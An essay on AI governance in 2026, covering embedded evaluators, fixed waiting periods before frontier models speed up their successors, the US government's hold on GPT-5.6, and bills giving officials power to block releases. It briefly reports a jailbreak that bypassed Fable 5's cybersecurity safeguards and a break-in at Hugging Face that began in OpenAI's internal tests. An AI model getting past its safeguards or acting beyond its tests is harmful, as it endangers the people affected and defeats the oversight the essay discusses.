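Outsiders can't tell whether a company follows its own rules unless somebody can check. In September 2026, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access to Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted them to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims to do, in training as well as at release. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* quotes Altman's reply that OpenAI "will do the same".

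NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that evaluators were promised access to Anthropic's offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings independently, subject to limited restrictions for confidentiality and security. According to Johnson, Anthropic had brought in METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture by the end of November.

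The companies seem to have kept the promise only in part. Mowshowitz welcomes their efforts but says evaluators are not getting everything an employee would, because companies have intellectual property to hide and full access is expensive and annoying to arrange. METR's published assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic shows one consequence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a sound reason, since publishing methods for building AI faster would defeat the purpose of slowing down. But the public then has to rely on METR's judgement without seeing much of the evidence behind it.

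Evaluators can raise the expected cost of breaking a safety promise by making exposure more likely. Suppose a company would gain $300 million by quietly skipping a safeguard, but would lose $1 billion in customers and staff if people found out. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $100 million, so skipping the safeguard pays. If evaluators raise the chance to 60%, the expected loss is $600 million, more than the gain. But if the safeguard would delay a product, and avoiding that delay were worth $700 million, the company would still profit by skipping it. The company could also change its promise openly, and then evaluators would have no hidden violation to expose.

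A government-backed version of this arrangement has similar limits. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a one-page White House accord, agreeing to monitor their models, set up internal teams, hire outside auditors and have their boards review compliance. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and that Trump described it as "self-policing". According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies are to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. These milestones set deadlines for checking models but no conditions under which a company must hold one back.

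### Fixed waiting periods

A waiting period doesn't require anyone to judge how dangerous a model is. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. The aim is to stop each model from immediately speeding up work on its successor. In the same essay, he proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

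Suppose a company trains a new model every 120 days, and each one lets researchers work 50% faster than the previous one. If researchers had to wait 14 days before using each new model, they would get about 4% less done over each 120-day period than with no wait. They would get about 17% less done with a 60-day wait, and 25% less with a 90-day wait. If only one company adopted the 90-day wait, it would soon fall behind its competitors, which is the best reason for requiring all developers to wait that long by law.

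The rule restricts Anthropic's research but not its sales, so a 14-day wait does the company little harm. Because work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, Anthropic can keep improving its safeguards during the wait, unlike in the pre-release freeze that backfires in Qi's economic model.

That exemption is also the rule's main weakness. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself where safety research ends and capabilities research begins, and that outsiders can't see whether it is keeping to the rule. The line is hard to draw even in good faith, because a better method for making a model follow instructions makes the model both safer and more productive as a researcher. Embedded evaluators could help by examining what staff use the new model for.

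The blog is equally sceptical of Anthropic's delay to its next training run, since only the company's documents show when the run was supposed to start. But it notes that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market debut disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the author believes that Anthropic did postpone something. Securities law can therefore make a company's account of a delay more credible, although it does not oblige the company to delay.

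Amodei is open to limits on computing power for AI research but, according to Johnson, is more enthusiastic about pausing training until a model has matching safeguards. Such a pause would reward a company for finishing its safety work early, but someone would have to decide when the safeguards were good enough. Amodei suggests that Congress could give this decision to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has since been renamed.

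### How officials held back GPT-5.6

In June 2026, US officials delayed the general release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had planned for 26 June. The day before that date, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had asked for a restricted launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that the government wanted to be sure of the safeguards. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

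OpenAI agreed to release its most powerful model first to a small group of partners. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) explain in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company gave the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback on them. The model reached the public on 9 July, 13 days later than planned.

OpenAI's own threshold would not have caused this delay. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the most capable version was below the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI accepted the restriction as the quickest way to a general release, but objected that such a process should not become the "long-term default". It argued that the restriction kept its best tools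 from security staff, among others.

The officials had little formal authority. On 2 June, Trump had signed an executive order asking agencies to design a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models. A developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. The agencies had 60 days to design the process, so it did not yet exist when they asked OpenAI to wait. The order also ruled out using it to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

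But the government had another means of pressure. On 12 June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had withdrawn both. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* attributes the restrictions to a jailbreak that let users bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Members of both parties in Congress questioned the restrictions' legal basis. The department lifted them at the end of the month, but *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the department reserved the right to reconsider.

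The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to other developers. When OpenAI received its request two weeks later, refusing would have been a considerable risk. The White House denies running a licensing system, and an official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) insists that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. Axios also reported that OpenAI had been working with the administration since before Anthropic's withdrawal, so fear may not fully explain its response.

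During the delay, CAISI ran more tests and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI also kept testing with human attackers and asked its first users whether the safeguards were blocking legitimate work. Altman later said the company had made "many changes" after exchanges with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). This suggests that the delay achieved something, but the officials had published no criteria for passing, so outsiders can't tell whether the officials caught a serious fault or postponed a model that was already safe enough.

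The review also covered only the public launch. A government check on what customers receive would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's internal tests.

### Legal powers to block a release

Few governments have an explicit power to stop a dangerous model. The table lists the main powers and proposals as of early December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | Power over a release |
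|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its availability or have it withdrawn, but developers need no approval beforehand |
| US export controls | In force, and used against Anthropic in June 2026 | The Commerce Department can cut off foreign users |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
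| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release |

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If obeying the Act would cost that company €1 billion, it might prefer to pay the fine. It would find it harder to treat losing access to the European market as a business expense.

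*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three American proposals. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and public deployment, so the law could cover cases like the Hugging Face break-in. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models become more capable. The other two bills would leave testing to independent organisations.

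The SAFE AI Act's greatest weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. A company that trained a new model every 120 days would train four more in that time. A law can protect a delay from commercial pressure better than a company policy can, but it takes longer to write and is harder to correct.

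### Objections to outside control

One objection is that established companies will use safety rules to keep out competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks Clark and Amodei believe what they say about the dangers of AI.

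A rule can protect large companies even when its supporters are sincere. A review that costs $10 million takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one earning $100 million. In June 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that such a requirement would favour well-funded companies and might shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market.

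Anthropic's own proposal that month partly addresses the objection. It would let a government agency block or withdraw models. This power would cover only developers that train with very large amounts of computing power and also either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research, so most start-ups would be exempt. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic would review the limits every year because a small developer may eventually be able to build a hazardous model cheaply.

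Another objection is that testing changes little if nothing follows from a bad result. The leading companies already test their models, and Mowshowitz doubts that requiring tests and audits would by itself make companies act on the results. He also expects that companies could satisfy a reporting requirement without being candid, citing Anthropic, which wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept its more serious one separately. These concerns are a good reason to decide in advance what result would block a release. The three bills would partly address the objection by giving officials the power to block a release, but officials would still have to be willing to use it.

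That willingness may depend on politics. Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who says the United States has an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Without published criteria or a right of appeal, a company can't easily show that officials have treated it unfairly. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of "potential weaponization" against companies that fall out with the administration. Anthropic was already in court with the Defense Department when the Commerce Department restricted its models. The restrictions may still have been justified, but the secrecy makes it hard to tell.

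Officials can also be too lenient. All three bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department. The department's secretary, Howard Lutnick, faces an inquiry by House Democrats into whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family influenced his decisions about a company suspected of smuggling chips. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Whatever the inquiry finds, moving a decision from a company to a government department doesn't remove commercial interests from it. The secretary also answers to a president who had publicly rejected a slowdown.

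The Center for American Progress proposes letting the government restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. These checks would make it harder for officials to punish critics or favour friends. They would be less effective against an official who never blocks a model, because a court usually needs a decision to review.

### What has held when waiting was expensive

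The government's interventions are the clearest cases of outsiders keeping a company from selling a model it wanted to sell. They delayed GPT-5.6 by 13 days and kept Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks. The officials lost no revenue by waiting, and they could threaten something worse than a short delay. Neither case shows that officials would hold out for six months against a company whose domestic or Chinese rivals were catching up.

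OpenAI's threshold also held in August 2026, but by then the Hugging Face break-in had made rushing a release look worse than usual. A threshold is less reliable when the company can change it before the next expensive delay, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. Evaluators make it riskier for a company to break a rule secretly, but they can't prevent it from relaxing the rule openly. Anthropic's 14-day wait is too new, and costs the company too little, to have been a real test.

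The longest delay, several times as long as either government hold, was a company's own decision. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic could do this partly because it was ahead, and a company in second place would have needed a rule that also bound the leader.
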